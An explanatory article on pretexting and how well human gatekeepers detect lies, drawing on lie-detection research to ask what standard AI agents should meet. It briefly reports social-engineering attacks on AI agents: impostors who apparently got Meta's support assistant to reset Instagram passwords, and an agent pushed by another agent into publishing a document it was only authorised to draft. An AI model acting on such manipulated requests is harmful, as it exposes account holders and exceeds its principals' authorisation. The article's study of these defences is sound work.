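# How well human gatekeepers spotted pretexters, and whether AI agents should be held to that standard

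## What does a gatekeeper have to decide?

Pretexting means using an invented identity or story to obtain access, money or information. It often happens over the phone. Someone calls a company's help desk, gives an employee's name, says they can't get into their account, and asks for a new password. Most such callers are who they say they are and have forgotten their password. Occasionally the caller is a stranger who found the name on a networking site and will use the new password to get into the company's systems. The help desk worker has a few minutes to decide whether the caller is really the employee.

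That worker is a gatekeeper, someone who decides whether to grant a request for something protected. Bank clerks, receptionists and payroll staff are gatekeepers too. AI agents, which are AI models that can use tools to take actions such as resetting a password or sending money, increasingly do this job as well. In May 2026, impostors apparently tricked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting the passwords of Instagram accounts (Krebs on Security, 2026). How well people do this job, and whether their record should guide what we demand of AI agents, depends a good deal on what the job involves.

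US law uses the word pretexting more narrowly. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers financial privacy, prohibits obtaining consumers' financial information under false pretenses. The Federal Trade Commission publication *The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* counts fraudulent statements and impersonation among those pretenses. The leaflet *Pretexting* explains that looking up facts on the public record, such as whether someone owns their home, does not count as pretexting. But a pretexter can use such facts to prepare, so reciting them does very little to prove a caller's identity.

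Social engineering is the wider practice of deceiving or pressuring people or AI agents into acting against the interests they guard. The definition in the *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, covers only the deception of "an individual". *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) extends the idea to attempts on AI agents, regardless of who or what sends the message.

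A gatekeeper can decide by judgment, based on what the requester says and how they say it, or by external verification. External verification is a check against something the requester's words cannot change, such as a call to the number on file or a security key. The difference is central to a lawsuit that Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, brought against its help-desk contractor, Cognizant. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that partial transcripts in the suit show a caller saying he can't connect because he has no password, and a support worker offering to provide one. Clorox alleges that the staff did nothing to establish who was calling. Under Clorox's rules, as The Record describes them from the suit, staff were to use a verification tool called MyID or, if it was unavailable, ask for the manager's name and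 the account username. Cognizant responds that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably.

The fallback on Clorox's list is a weak check. The desk compares the answer with a record the caller cannot alter, but anyone who has learned the manager's name will pass. NIST reserves the word "authentication" for a stronger check, in which a person proves possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or security key, already tied to the account. Someone who calls for a reset says they have lost that authenticator, so the desk has to rely on something else, which makes the call attractive to a pretexter.

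A check also has to rely on something the impostor can't control, which is stricter than requiring it to happen outside the conversation. A gatekeeper can roughly meet this condition by calling the number on file, but not by calling a number the caller has just read out. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes AI agents that could validate an identity only through platforms an attacker might have compromised, and that often had no trusted third party to ask elsewhere.

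### Two ways to be wrong

The requester is either genuine or an impostor, and the gatekeeper either grants the request or refuses it.

| | Gatekeeper grants | Gatekeeper refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine requester** | Correct acceptance | False refusal |
| **Impostor** | False acceptance | Correct refusal |

The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors who get through. The false refusal rate, also called over-refusal in benchmarks for AI models, is the share of genuine requesters whom the gatekeeper turns away. Both measures are standard in testing fingerprint readers and similar devices. Mansfield and Wayman (2002) tried to standardize the terms in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* because some specialists used "false rejection" for what others called "false acceptance". They counted by transaction, which may include several attempts. This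 makes a large difference at a help desk, since an impostor who fails can hang up and try a colleague. If each call had an independent one in ten chance of success, an impostor who called up to five times would get in about 41 percent of the time.

Neither rate depends on the base rate, the share of all requesters who are impostors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a help desk takes 1,000 reset calls a month and ten come from impostors, a base rate of 1 percent. Three desks might handle those calls as follows.

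| Desk | Impostors let in (of 10) | Genuine callers refused (of 990) | Calls decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants everything | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 990 | 1.0% |
| Checks callers | 2 | 50 | 94.8% |

The last column is what people usually mean by accuracy, and on that measure a desk that hands a password to anyone ranks above one that stops eight impostors in ten. If the mix were 500 impostors and 500 genuine callers, with the same error rates, the desk that checks callers would score about 87 percent and the other two would score 50 percent each. A single accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of callers, and even then it does not show whether the mistakes harmed the company or its staff.

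A desk that refuses every request has a false acceptance rate of zero, but it is useless because it also turns away legitimate callers. It would still get full marks on a test made up only of attacks. To avoid this problem, Boots requires a safeguard on an AI agent to reduce violations without lowering the agent's success at legitimate tasks by more than five percentage points.

A gatekeeper can be more or less demanding between the two extremes. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors* explains the choice with a phone that unlocks when software scores a finger's resemblance to the stored print above a threshold. If the threshold is too low, anyone can open the phone, and if it is too high, the owner struggles to. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains that, for a test of any given quality, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the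 other. A better test can reduce both. A clerk taking a call also has a threshold, in that the call has to sound odd enough before the clerk says no, though nobody has written it down as a number.

The chance that a suspicious caller is a pretexter depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the share of all callers who are pretexters. The National Research Council illustrates the effect of base rates with a hypothetical lie detector, more accurate than it thought real polygraphs were likely to be in the field, set to flag 80 percent of guilty people. Among 10,000 employees of whom ten are spies, the test catches eight spies and also flags roughly 1,600 innocent people, so only about one in 200 flagged employees is a spy. Among 10,000 criminal suspects of whom half are guilty, the same test at the same threshold catches 4,000 guilty people and flags about 800 innocent ones, so about five in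 six flagged suspects are guilty. A help desk is much more like the first case because few callers are pretexters, so most of the callers who sound wrong to a vigilant clerk will be genuine.

The base rate of fraudulent calls is easy to get badly wrong. In March 2025 the Social Security Administration, which pays US state pensions, stated in *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) that about 40 percent of its direct deposit fraud involved someone phoning to change bank details. In a television interview quoted by Fortune (2025), an engineer on DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, turned this into the claim that 40 percent of the agency's calls came from fraudsters. The share of fraudulent calls could be far lower than that. If 400 of 1,000 frauds a year came by phone, among a million calls, the share would be 0.04 percent.

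The agency then added anti-fraud checks to benefit claims made by phone. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025), citing an internal document, reported that the checks found two claims with a high probability of fraud out of more than 110,000, while retirement claim processing slowed by 25 percent. Much of the delay came from a three-day hold on every phone claim, a policy the agency soon moved to change, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025). A hold delays the decision, and each held claim still ends in one of the four outcomes. But waiting is a burden, and when impostors are rare, it falls almost entirely on genuine requesters.

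The figure of two in 110,000 counts only the fraud that the checks detected among claims for benefits, so it isn't the base rate either. According to an update in Government Executive, a senior adviser at the agency told Nextgov/FCW that it had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts in 30 days across all direct-deposit transactions, by phone and online. So even within one organisation, the base rate may vary a great deal with what the caller is asking for. Nobody can simply look it up, because the help desk records a successful pretexter as a genuine employee.

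The right balance between the two errors depends on the request. Granting an impostor a password reset can expose a whole network, while refusing a valid pension claim can leave someone without income. In its digital identity guidelines, NIST asks organisations to weigh the risk of impersonation against the needs of the people they serve, and suggests that an online service can require less proof for its less sensitive functions.

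### Lying, identity and entitlement

A gatekeeper has to decide whether the speaker is lying, whether the speaker is who they claim to be, and whether that person is entitled to what they ask for. People often confuse these three questions, and the word "impostor" suggests there is only one.

An accounts clerk rings the personnel office, gives her real name, and asks for a colleague's salary record because she is curious what he earns. She would pass a perfect lie detector test and a perfect identity check, but she still isn't allowed to see the record. The two error rates do not cover her case, since she is not an impostor. A gatekeeper could have a false acceptance rate of zero and still give files to genuine staff who have no right to them.

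A person can also lie and still be entitled to what he asks for. An employee who has forgotten his password for the third time this month may be embarrassed and blame a broken laptop, but he is who he says he is and is entitled to a reset. In other cases, an honest person passes on someone else's lie. A temporary worker might believe an email from someone posing as the finance director and ask the payments desk to release a transfer. The worker is honest and correctly identified. The lie was in the email, which the payments desk never saw, so listening closely to the worker's voice won't reveal it.

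Boots describes a similar case between AI agents. An organisation asks its agent to draft an event brief, and another agent offers to help check the facts. Later the second agent claims to be in charge of verification, says the facts are correct and presses for the brief to go out at once. It may really be in charge of verification, but the organisation authorised only a draft, and an agreement to help with a draft does not extend to publishing it. Boots therefore treats the sender's identity, the evidence for its claims and permission for the action as separate questions.

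Entitlement has several parts. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), a study of online flat-hunting, lists four conditions that must all hold before a renter can safely pay. The contact must have the authority they claim and control over this particular property, there must be enough independent evidence, and the money or documents must go through an authorised channel. A real letting agent with no connection to the flat fails the condition on control. In another of the paper's cases, the contact, property and process all appear legitimate, but the renter is steered to an unauthorised payment page. The help-desk equivalent would be a legitimate password reset where the new password goes to the wrong address.

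The condition about evidence differs from the rest because it concerns what the gatekeeper knows, and a true claim may still lack support. If a clerk skips every check and the caller happens to be genuine, the result still counts as a correct acceptance in the table of outcomes. Many security managers would prefer a more careful clerk who turns away a genuine employee who cannot prove anything, even though that counts as a false refusal. Luck should even out over many calls, but a handful of cases is weak evidence of how good the procedure was.

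Different kinds of research address different parts of the gatekeeper's decision. In lie-detection experiments, people hear or watch statements and judge which are true, so the results measure how well people can tell whether a speaker is lying. That skill is relevant to pretexting because an impostor must say something false, but it would not by itself have stopped the curious clerk or the deceived temp.

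Tests on staff measure the whole decision to grant or refuse a request, including any judgment about whether the requester is lying. The British research centre CREST describes three such tests, in which a caller urged employees to install software, a visitor asked for their electronic office keys, and an email asked for their network credentials. Nobody asked the employees whether they thought the stranger was lying. Someone who handed over a key may have believed the story, given it no thought, or felt it was rude to say no, and someone who refused may have been following a rule without suspecting anything. The tests are therefore realistic, but they are poor evidence of how well people detect lies. They also included no genuine requesters, so they can give a false acceptance rate but not a false refusal rate.

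For AI agents, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that lead to the protected action. It is similar to the false acceptance rate, but it can miss an agent's errors of judgment. An agent may accept a false claim of authority and try to publish the document, only for a separate permission check to block it. The attack then counts as a failure even though the agent was fooled. Boots handles this by scoring an agent's requests separately from the actions that go through.

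## How well do people tell lies from truth by listening?

A help desk worker who decides by judgment alone has to hear some difference between an honest caller and a lying one. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis, pools results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. The earliest study dates from 1941. On average the judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. They recognised 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies. Gatekeepers who acted on those judgments would have let in 53 percent of the liars and turned away 39 percent of the honest people.

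### How the experiments work

The researchers asked volunteers, usually students, to lie or tell the truth about an opinion or something they had seen or done. Other volunteers, acting as judges, watched or listened to the recordings and said which statements were lies. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements, each by a different speaker, and a typical statement lasted 52 seconds. The judges had no lie detector, no special training from the researchers and no way to look anything up.

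For *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) recorded 14 people who each described one bad experience that had happened to them and one they had made up. The research assistants knew the speakers personally, so they could confirm which story was true. Each of 246 participants then judged four true stories and four false ones.

Almost all researchers use this even split. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges that Bond and DePaulo analysed, exactly half the statements were lies. An even split makes the score easy to interpret, because someone who believes everybody or nobody gets 50 percent. Any score reliably above that has to come from telling lies and truths apart. The drawback is that very few gatekeepers deal with as many liars as honest people.

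The results vary surprisingly little. Among the 292 groups that gave simple lie-or-truth verdicts, average accuracy ranged from 31 to 73 percent, but fewer than one group in seven scored above 60, and small studies produced most of the scatter. The study with the most judgments (10,304) found an average accuracy of 54.3 percent. The ability to detect lies is much too weak to protect a password, though Bond and DePaulo point out that it is real and larger than about 60 percent of the effects that social psychologists study.

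More recent studies also found that people judge honest speakers more accurately than liars. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, 79 percent of the observers who judged an honest interviewee were right, compared with 47 percent of those who judged a liar. In *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, non-autistic observers correctly judged 70 percent of the honest speakers and 45 percent of the liars. Autistic observers did about as well with the honest speakers but identified only 26 percent of the liars.

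Most of these judges could see the speaker, which a help desk worker usually can't, but this seems to matter little. In experiments that compared media directly, Bond and DePaulo found that people did about as well from sound alone or a written transcript as from video with sound, and worse from silent video. Bogaard and her colleagues expected the sight of the speaker to distract people, but found no significant difference between video, audio and transcript.

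Other features of a pretexting call probably do favour the caller, though the effects are small. Lies are harder to spot when the liar has had time to prepare, and a pretexter normally has. People are also more inclined to believe someone they are talking to than someone they are only observing. Judges with some earlier exposure to a speaker were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those with none, and a clerk has usually never spoken to the caller before.

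A clerk can't solve this problem by becoming more or less suspicious. Bond and DePaulo also calculated d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which measures how different lies and truths seem to listeners, regardless of how readily they call something a lie. It averaged 0.24. Suppose that clerks' impressions of honest and lying callers follow two bell curves of equal width, 0.24 standard deviations apart. A clerk who wanted to turn away no more than 5 percent of honest callers would then catch only about 8 percent of liars, and catching 90 percent of liars would mean turning away about 85 percent of honest callers.

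### Do some people have the knack?

Police officers and judges seem to be little better than students at detecting lies, despite being lied to more often. In 20 comparisons that Bond and DePaulo found, experts and non-experts judged the same statements, and the experts did worse by a fortieth of a standard deviation, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference. Across separate studies, experts were right 54.5 percent of the time and non-experts 53.3 percent, but most of that gap disappeared after adjustment for other differences between the studies. Aamodt and Custer's *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, a meta-analysis from the same year, put professionals at 55.51 percent and students and other citizens at 54.22 percent.

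Professionals may differ from other people more in attitude than in skill. In the comparison across studies, Bond and DePaulo's experts were more likely than other people to call a speaker a liar. The experts included police, customs officials, job interviewers and auditors, but the list of occupations does not mention bank clerks or help desk workers. The evidence about gatekeepers is therefore indirect, although it would be surprising if they had a skill that detectives lack.

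People differ little in their ability to detect lies. Bond and DePaulo corrected judges' scores for chance in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008) and found that this ability had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. People differed more in how inclined they were to believe others. Some people score well in any single experiment, but luck produces high scores too. If 41 judges each had exactly a 54 percent chance of being right about each of 16 statements, about three of them would get 12 or more right. An employer who chose the clerks who caught the most liars in a short test would therefore mostly be choosing people who were lucky or inclined to disbelieve others.

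### Why is accuracy so low?

Listeners might miss lies because they pay attention to the wrong things, or because liars give very little away. Surveys seem to support the first explanation, though people may not know what actually sways them. In 51 of 58 countries, the most common belief about liars was that they avoid eye contact, which is not a valid sign of lying.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, therefore examined which speakers people disbelieve, rather than which cues people say they rely on. They covered 66 cues, meaning features of a speaker's behaviour, speech or appearance. Eye contact was only weakly related to being thought a liar, with a correlation of −0.15 (0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one). People were much more likely to disbelieve speakers who seemed incompetent, or whose stories were implausible or seemed to contradict themselves.

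Hartwig and Bond then compared these cues with the ones that really accompany lying. Across 57 cues, the correlations with seeming to lie matched the correlations with lying fairly well, at 0.59, and at 0.72 in the 25 samples where researchers had measured both together. So listeners mostly interpret the cues in the right direction but give them too much weight. The average cue had a correlation of about 0.25 with seeming to lie and only 0.09 with lying.

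To work out what limits accuracy most, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, a method that the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised for studying judgments based on uncertain clues. It breaks accuracy into three factors:

accuracy = how well cues predict lying × how well cues predict listeners' verdicts × how well the two predictions match

All of these are correlations, estimated as 0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93. The 0.63 is below 1 partly because listeners don't use the cues consistently. The 0.93 means listeners weight the cues almost as they should. With perfect consistency and weights, both numbers would be 1, but accuracy would still be only 0.36. In lens-model studies of other kinds of judgment, the average correlation between the cues and the right answer is 0.80. If lying were that predictable, the same listeners would reach an accuracy of about 0.47.

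The 0.93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing 0.21 by the other two numbers, which assumes that the errors in the two predictions are unrelated. If those errors are slightly correlated, as researchers have found for other judgments, the figure falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. The weakness of the cues would still be the main limit. The cues may be even weaker than the literature suggests, since *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to show that small studies and selective publication may have greatly inflated many of the reported effects.

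Giving clerks a list of telltale signs of lying would probably not help a company much. In an experiment by Bogaard and her colleagues, participants who knew more about which verbal cues are valid found true stories slightly more believable, with a correlation of 0.14, but their knowledge was not detectably related to how they rated false stories.

Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, suggests that people beat chance despite such weak cues because a small share of people are terrible liars who usually give themselves away, while most others lie quite well. As an illustration, if 8 percent of speakers were completely transparent, whether lying or honest, and judges guessed about everyone else, accuracy would be 54 percent. This matters for pretexting because experimenters make everybody lie, including people who are bad at it and hate doing it, whereas people who choose to impersonate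 employees for a living are presumably not transparent.

### Do people know more than they can say?

Some psychologists have argued that people detect lies but lose the information when they stop to think. Ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney (2014), in *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection*, showed participants videos of suspects in a staged theft. Participants were poor at saying who was lying, but in a timed sorting task they were quicker to associate the liars with words about deception. Franz and von Luxburg objected the following year that a difference in average reaction times does not mean anyone could use them to classify individual suspects. A clerk would have to judge individuals, and would also need some way of noticing the reaction.

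*The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) makes a related case against deliberate suspicion. Participants put in a distrustful frame of mind rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, which is worse than guessing. The paper suggests that distrust makes people think consciously, and so rely on false beliefs about how liars behave.

Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, replied that this cannot explain the result. Averted eyes don't reliably indicate either lying or honesty, so looking for them should pull accuracy towards chance, not far below it. In the second of the two experiments, the effect was about two standard deviations in the wrong direction, whereas the wider literature shows a small effect in the right one. Levine suggested that a small set of speakers can easily include several smooth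 liars and awkward honest people. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, stood by the finding and cited earlier evidence that conscious thought can hinder lie detection. Levine's argument seems stronger, at least about the size of the effect. The dispute doesn't give a help desk a usable way to catch more liars by instinct.

### Truth bias and rare impostors

Levine's broader explanation of people's errors is truth-default theory. It holds that people presume others to be honest unless something prompts them to consider a lie. Since most of what people say to each other is true, the presumption is usually right and saves a great deal of effort, at the price of an occasional deception. The resulting tendency to judge statements honest more often than not, whether or not they are, is called truth bias. Bond and DePaulo's judges called about 56 percent of statements true, although usually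 only half of them were. (AI models may err the other way, since MSUToday (2025) describes a study that found them biased towards seeing lies.)

Truth bias makes people more accurate about truths than about lies, which Levine calls the veracity effect. An overall figure such as 54 percent therefore combines two quite different success rates, and depends on how many of the statements were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data in light of this effect, and considers the implications of the usual fifty-fifty split between truths and lies. In the original data, groups of judges who caught more of the lies tended to recognise fewer of the truths, with a correlation of −0.53, which suggests that the groups differed mainly in suspicion and much less in skill.

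Hee Sun Park and Levine turned the point into a formula that predicts accuracy for any mix of liars and honest people:

accuracy = base rate × lie accuracy + (1 − base rate) × truth accuracy

In the earlier example, a help desk had 10 impostors among 1,000 callers. If every impostor lies and every genuine caller tells the truth, the base rate of lying is 1 percent. With Bond and DePaulo's accuracy rates of 47 percent for lies and 61 percent for truths, overall accuracy is 0.01 × 47 + 0.99 × 61, or 60.9 percent. The table compares this with the accuracy at desks that have more impostors.

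| Impostors among 1,000 callers | Callers judged correctly | Callers flagged as liars | Impostors among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 540 | 430 | 235 (55%) |
| 100 | 596 | 398 | 47 (12%) |
| 10 | 609 | 391 | fewer than 5 (1.2%) |

Accuracy rises as impostors become rarer, even though the staff have not improved, and their suspicions become almost worthless. At the desk with 10 impostors, a caller has a 1 percent chance of being one. After a clerk judges that a caller is lying, that chance is 1.2 percent. If staff checked the identity of only the callers they suspected, they would check 386 genuine callers and still miss more than half of the impostors.

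A general warning to staff would probably not help much either. Levine reports that warnings about deception reduce truth bias without removing it, so people catch more lies but disbelieve more truths, and the gains and losses roughly cancel out. They cancel only in a test where half the statements are lies. Suppose a warning raised the share of lies caught from 47 to 57 percent and cut the share of truths believed from 61 to 51 percent. Accuracy in the laboratory would stay at 54 percent, but the help desk would catch one more impostor in every 1,000 calls and flag 99 more genuine callers. Staffing the desk with suspicious people might have a similar effect. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a replication in which trusting people showed more truth bias than others but were no better or worse at detecting lies.

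The psychologist Chris Street explains truth bias differently, describing people as adaptive lie detectors who use reliable cues when they have them and otherwise make an educated guess from the situation. They usually guess that a speaker is honest because most speakers are, but police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tend to disbelieve them. Since the cues are so weak and so few callers are impostors, believing a caller is the best guess.

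*Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares the two theories, which may have different implications for a help desk. If Levine is right, a clerk may never consider that a caller could be lying unless something raises the possibility. Street's theory implies that clerks already weigh what they know about callers, and would do better if they knew something more reliable than tone of voice. Both theories predict that people will mostly believe what they hear when almost everyone is honest, so an experiment to decide between them would have to measure more than how often clerks believe callers.

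### From the laboratory to the help desk

People in lie-detection experiments know that some of the speakers are lying and only have to work out which, while a help desk worker is trying to fix a problem, often with other callers waiting. Levine argues that if nobody raises the possibility of deception, it often doesn't come to mind, and people's accuracy at detecting lies as they hear them approaches zero. His favourite example is from psychology experiments, where an assistant often poses as a fellow participant and the real participants almost never suspect it. This is an observation from experience, not a measured rate, but the full title of *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019) also refers to the "low frequency" with which people assess honesty unprompted.

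A clerk who never wondered about any caller would catch no impostors. Real clerks have usually had some warning about fraud, so the share of impostors they notice may be between zero and 47 percent. That share probably depends on how recently someone reminded them about fraud and whether their work requires them to ask who is calling. They may not realise how little they notice, since people generally overestimate their ability to detect lies, as Levine (2022) notes in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*.

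The experiments also differ from pretexting in what the liar does. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which speakers played an imagined person in an imagined situation, which is close to what a pretexter does. Most of the speakers they included were lying as themselves. Impersonating a particular employee may be harder because there are more facts to get wrong, but a clerk will notice the mistakes only if he knows those facts or can look them up.

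Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy is within a few points of 50 percent even for high-stakes lies. Researchers have tested murderers' lies and deception in police interrogations, partly addressing a common objection that the lies in this research are trivial. A student who fibs about a film has little to lose, while a criminal may be frightened enough to show it. In experiments that varied the speakers' motivation, lies were slightly easier to detect when the speakers had a reason to succeed. Bond and DePaulo did not find that advantage when they compared across studies, where motivated speakers seemed less honest whether or not they were lying. In an experiment described in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, students recorded 200 videos about news events and had an incentive to be believed. The judges had an incentive to be right, but did little better than chance.

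None of those students risked prison, so the objection still has some force for police interviews. It is weaker for pretexting, because a caller who fails to get a password can hang up and try again, possibly from another country, and may be no more nervous than the students were.

Laboratory experiments may also underestimate how well people can detect lies. Questioning the speaker and checking the story can both improve accuracy, but judges in these experiments can do neither and must decide on the spot. People who describe how they discovered a lie in everyday life rarely mention how the liar behaved at the time. They usually cite physical evidence or something a third party told them, and the discovery often took days, weeks or months. A help desk needs that kind of evidence before the call ends, because an impostor who is given a password can use it immediately.

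## What helps people catch a false story?

For *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked people to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they found out. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) gives the study's main figures. About 32 percent of the lies came out through a third party, 18 percent through physical evidence and 8 percent through an unsolicited confession. Others came out through some combination of these. People caught only 14.9 percent of the lies as they heard them. They took more than a day to discover 60.3 percent, and more than a week to discover 39.7 percent.

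This method probably undercounts intuition because it counts only lies that people discovered and still remember. A clerk who dislikes the sound of a caller and refuses to help may never learn whether she was right, so she has no discovered lie to report. A hunch may also have led someone to look for evidence, even if they later remember only the evidence. Still, the delays are long, and Junger and colleagues cite several later studies with similar results.

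Fraud by strangers may be different, because the target often has to decide at once. Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 people in the Netherlands about 11 kinds of mostly online fraud and asked the 958 who had escaped an attempt why they hadn't fallen for it. About 69 percent had recognised the fraud, while only 7.8 percent had looked for more information, for example by asking someone else or contacting their bank.

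People who mentioned recognising the fraud were less likely to be victims, by a factor of 0.43, while those who mentioned any other strategy were more likely to be. People who escaped were explaining what had saved them, whereas victims were saying what might have, and most often they said they should have sought information. The result therefore doesn't show that checking is dangerous.

People recognize a false story most easily when they already know that impostors use it. Warning help desk staff about a script that impostors are using that month is more useful than telling them to be suspicious in general. But an impostor who asks for a password reset tells the same story as every genuine caller who has forgotten a password, so staff can't identify the impostor from the story alone.

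### Knowing what a true story would look like

People who know the setting can check a story against what they know, which Levine calls "content in context". Suppose a caller says he is locked out at the Denver office and needs a new password before a meeting there at ten. A clerk who knows that the Denver office closed in the spring can tell the story is false, however relaxed the caller sounds.

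Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), an account of a review by Levine, reports that some useful context, such as the basic facts of the crime under discussion, raised accuracy to as much as 75 percent in several experiments. It also describes a 2001 study in which college students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69 percent when the interviews they watched concerned issues on their own campus.

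These are large gains for people who only watched, but they would not be enough for a help desk. If 10 of 1,000 callers were impostors and clerks were right about 75 percent of both groups, they would catch seven or eight impostors and wrongly suspect about 248 genuine callers. Researchers also choose what context to supply, whereas a clerk at a large company may know nothing about the caller's office, and a pretexter who has researched it may know more.

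### Keeping evidence back

Interviewers can learn more from a piece of evidence if the other person doesn't know they have it. An interviewing method called the strategic use of evidence relies on this. The interviewer first lets the person give an account in their own words, then asks questions that cover the evidence without revealing it, and only then discloses it, usually a piece at a time. A truthful person has no reason to avoid the subject, but a liar has to guess what the interviewer knows and may deny something the evidence shows.

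Suppose a help desk's log shows that an employee's account signed in from the Leeds office at 8:40 this morning. Someone calls claiming to be the employee and asks for a password reset. If the clerk mentions the sign-in first, an impostor can agree that the account worked then and say it stopped working afterwards. The caller has to give an answer the clerk can check against the log if the clerk instead starts by asking when he last got in and where he was. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the caller is an impostor, since people forget and the sign-in may have been an intruder's, but it gives the clerk a specific discrepancy to resolve before giving anyone a password.

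Social Science Space reports 85 percent accuracy when interviewers withheld evidence in this way, compared with up to 77 percent for expert questioning in general. The review *Lie Detection: What Works?* is more cautious. It describes the evidence for asking for a free account and then gradually disclosing evidence as still emerging, and puts the detection rates of all current methods well below the standard of proof in a criminal court. Another review, *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, recommends showing that people's accounts clash with established facts, or with what they said on another occasion, instead of trying to see through them.

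All of this depends on having some evidence. Police usually have a case file and can postpone an interview until they have read it. A help desk has its records on the employee, and the method works only if the impostor can't see those records or guess what they contain.

### Do better questions help?

Merely asking questions does not seem to help people catch a false story, and may even help the liar. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which observers who hear someone question a speaker are more likely to believe the speaker's answers but no more accurate at judging whether they are true. A clerk who asks a few routine questions could therefore become more confident in a caller's story without getting any better at telling whether it is false.

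Skilled questioning can produce very different results. For *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (2014), Levine, Clare and colleagues gave people a chance to cheat and then had experts interview them. In the first experiment, 33 students took a hard quiz for cash prizes. As The Psychologist describes it, each had a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. When the researcher left the room, the students could look at the answer sheet, and four did.

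An expert then interviewed all 33 students and correctly identified who had cheated. According to Medical Xpress' *Experts close to perfect in determining truth in interrogations* (2014), he used the Reid Technique, an American method of police interrogation. His perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because calling every student honest would have been 88 percent accurate.

The second experiment is more convincing. Nearly 45 percent of the participants cheated, so calling everyone honest would have been right only about 55 percent of the time. Five US federal agents with long experience of interrogation questioned people however they liked, for three to 17 minutes, and were right in 87 of 89 interviews.

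The researchers also showed recordings of the interviews to people with no expertise. These viewers were right 79.1 percent of the time about the first set and 93.6 percent about the second, far above the usual average of 54 percent. They had asked no questions themselves, so most of what they needed was apparently in the answers the experts had drawn out.

*Accurate expert deception detection* (Levine and Blair, 2018) responds to an objection in Vrij, Meissner and Kassin's *Problems in expert deception detection and the risk of false confessions* (2015). Levine and Blair summarise the objection as being that the task was so easy that anyone could have done it perfectly, so the results did not demonstrate expertise. They reply that high accuracy is possible when what people say is revealing in its context and the interviewer can encourage an honest confession, and that real interviews often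 meet those conditions.

The viewers' scores partly support the critics, since judging the second set of interviews clearly took little expertise, but they don't show that an untrained person could have conducted those interviews. For a help desk, the interview conditions matter more than whether the interviewers were experts. The interviewers knew exactly what misconduct was possible and when it could have happened, and they could invite people to confess. A pretexter gains nothing by confessing and can end the call.

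The critics' title also mentions the danger of false confessions. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) review the interrogation tactics that can produce them. Few genuine employees will confess to being someone else, but they may sound like impostors if a clerk presses them hard. Levine himself warns that bad questions can make honest people appear guilty and leave the questioner less accurate than chance.

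### Mock passengers at the airport

The closest published test of gatekeepers facing pretexters is reported in *Finding a needle in a haystack* (2015). Ormerod and Dando sent people with false stories through airport security interviews for long-haul flights and compared two ways of questioning them.

The standard method, known as suspicious signs, was the one that security staff already used. Agents asked every passenger the same questions and watched for signs such as agitation, sweating or unsuitable clothing. Ormerod and Dando's alternative, Controlled Cognitive Engagement, is meant to feel like a chat to an honest traveller. In slides with the same title as the paper, Ormerod and Dando (2015) divide it into three stages:

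1. The agent puts the passenger at ease with some friendly conversation, and notes how they normally talk and behave.
2. The agent asks an open question that the passenger could not have predicted, perhaps about the relatives they are going to visit. The answer commits them to a version of the facts.
3. The agent tests that version by asking for something the passenger ought to know if it is true, and watches for a change in behaviour.

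The agent goes through three such cycles, then clears the passenger or selects them for further screening. Bower gives an example of the third stage in *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*. If someone claims to have studied at Oxford, the agent might ask how to get from the railway station to the university by public transport. A real graduate can answer easily, but an impostor who has memorised a college and a degree subject probably hasn't prepared for that question.

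The researchers randomly assigned 79 of 162 agents to learn the new method over a week in the classroom and a week on the job, and all but two passed. They used it on ordinary passengers for eight months while the other 83 agents carried on as before. During that time, 204 mock passengers came through, about one for every 1,000 genuine travellers, and the agents did not know who they were.

The mock passengers had good support for their false stories. Dando explains in The Conversation's *Airport security measures aren't good enough* that each received a valid ticket, an itinerary and a cover story a week in advance, and that the airline's database held a matching record. They arrived with passports and luggage, and earned £60 for taking part and another £60 if they got through. An agent "caught" them by selecting them for further screening.

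The table combines the trial's detection rates with interview figures from Dando and Ormerod's *Aviation security by consent* (2020), which used recordings of 120 genuine passengers.

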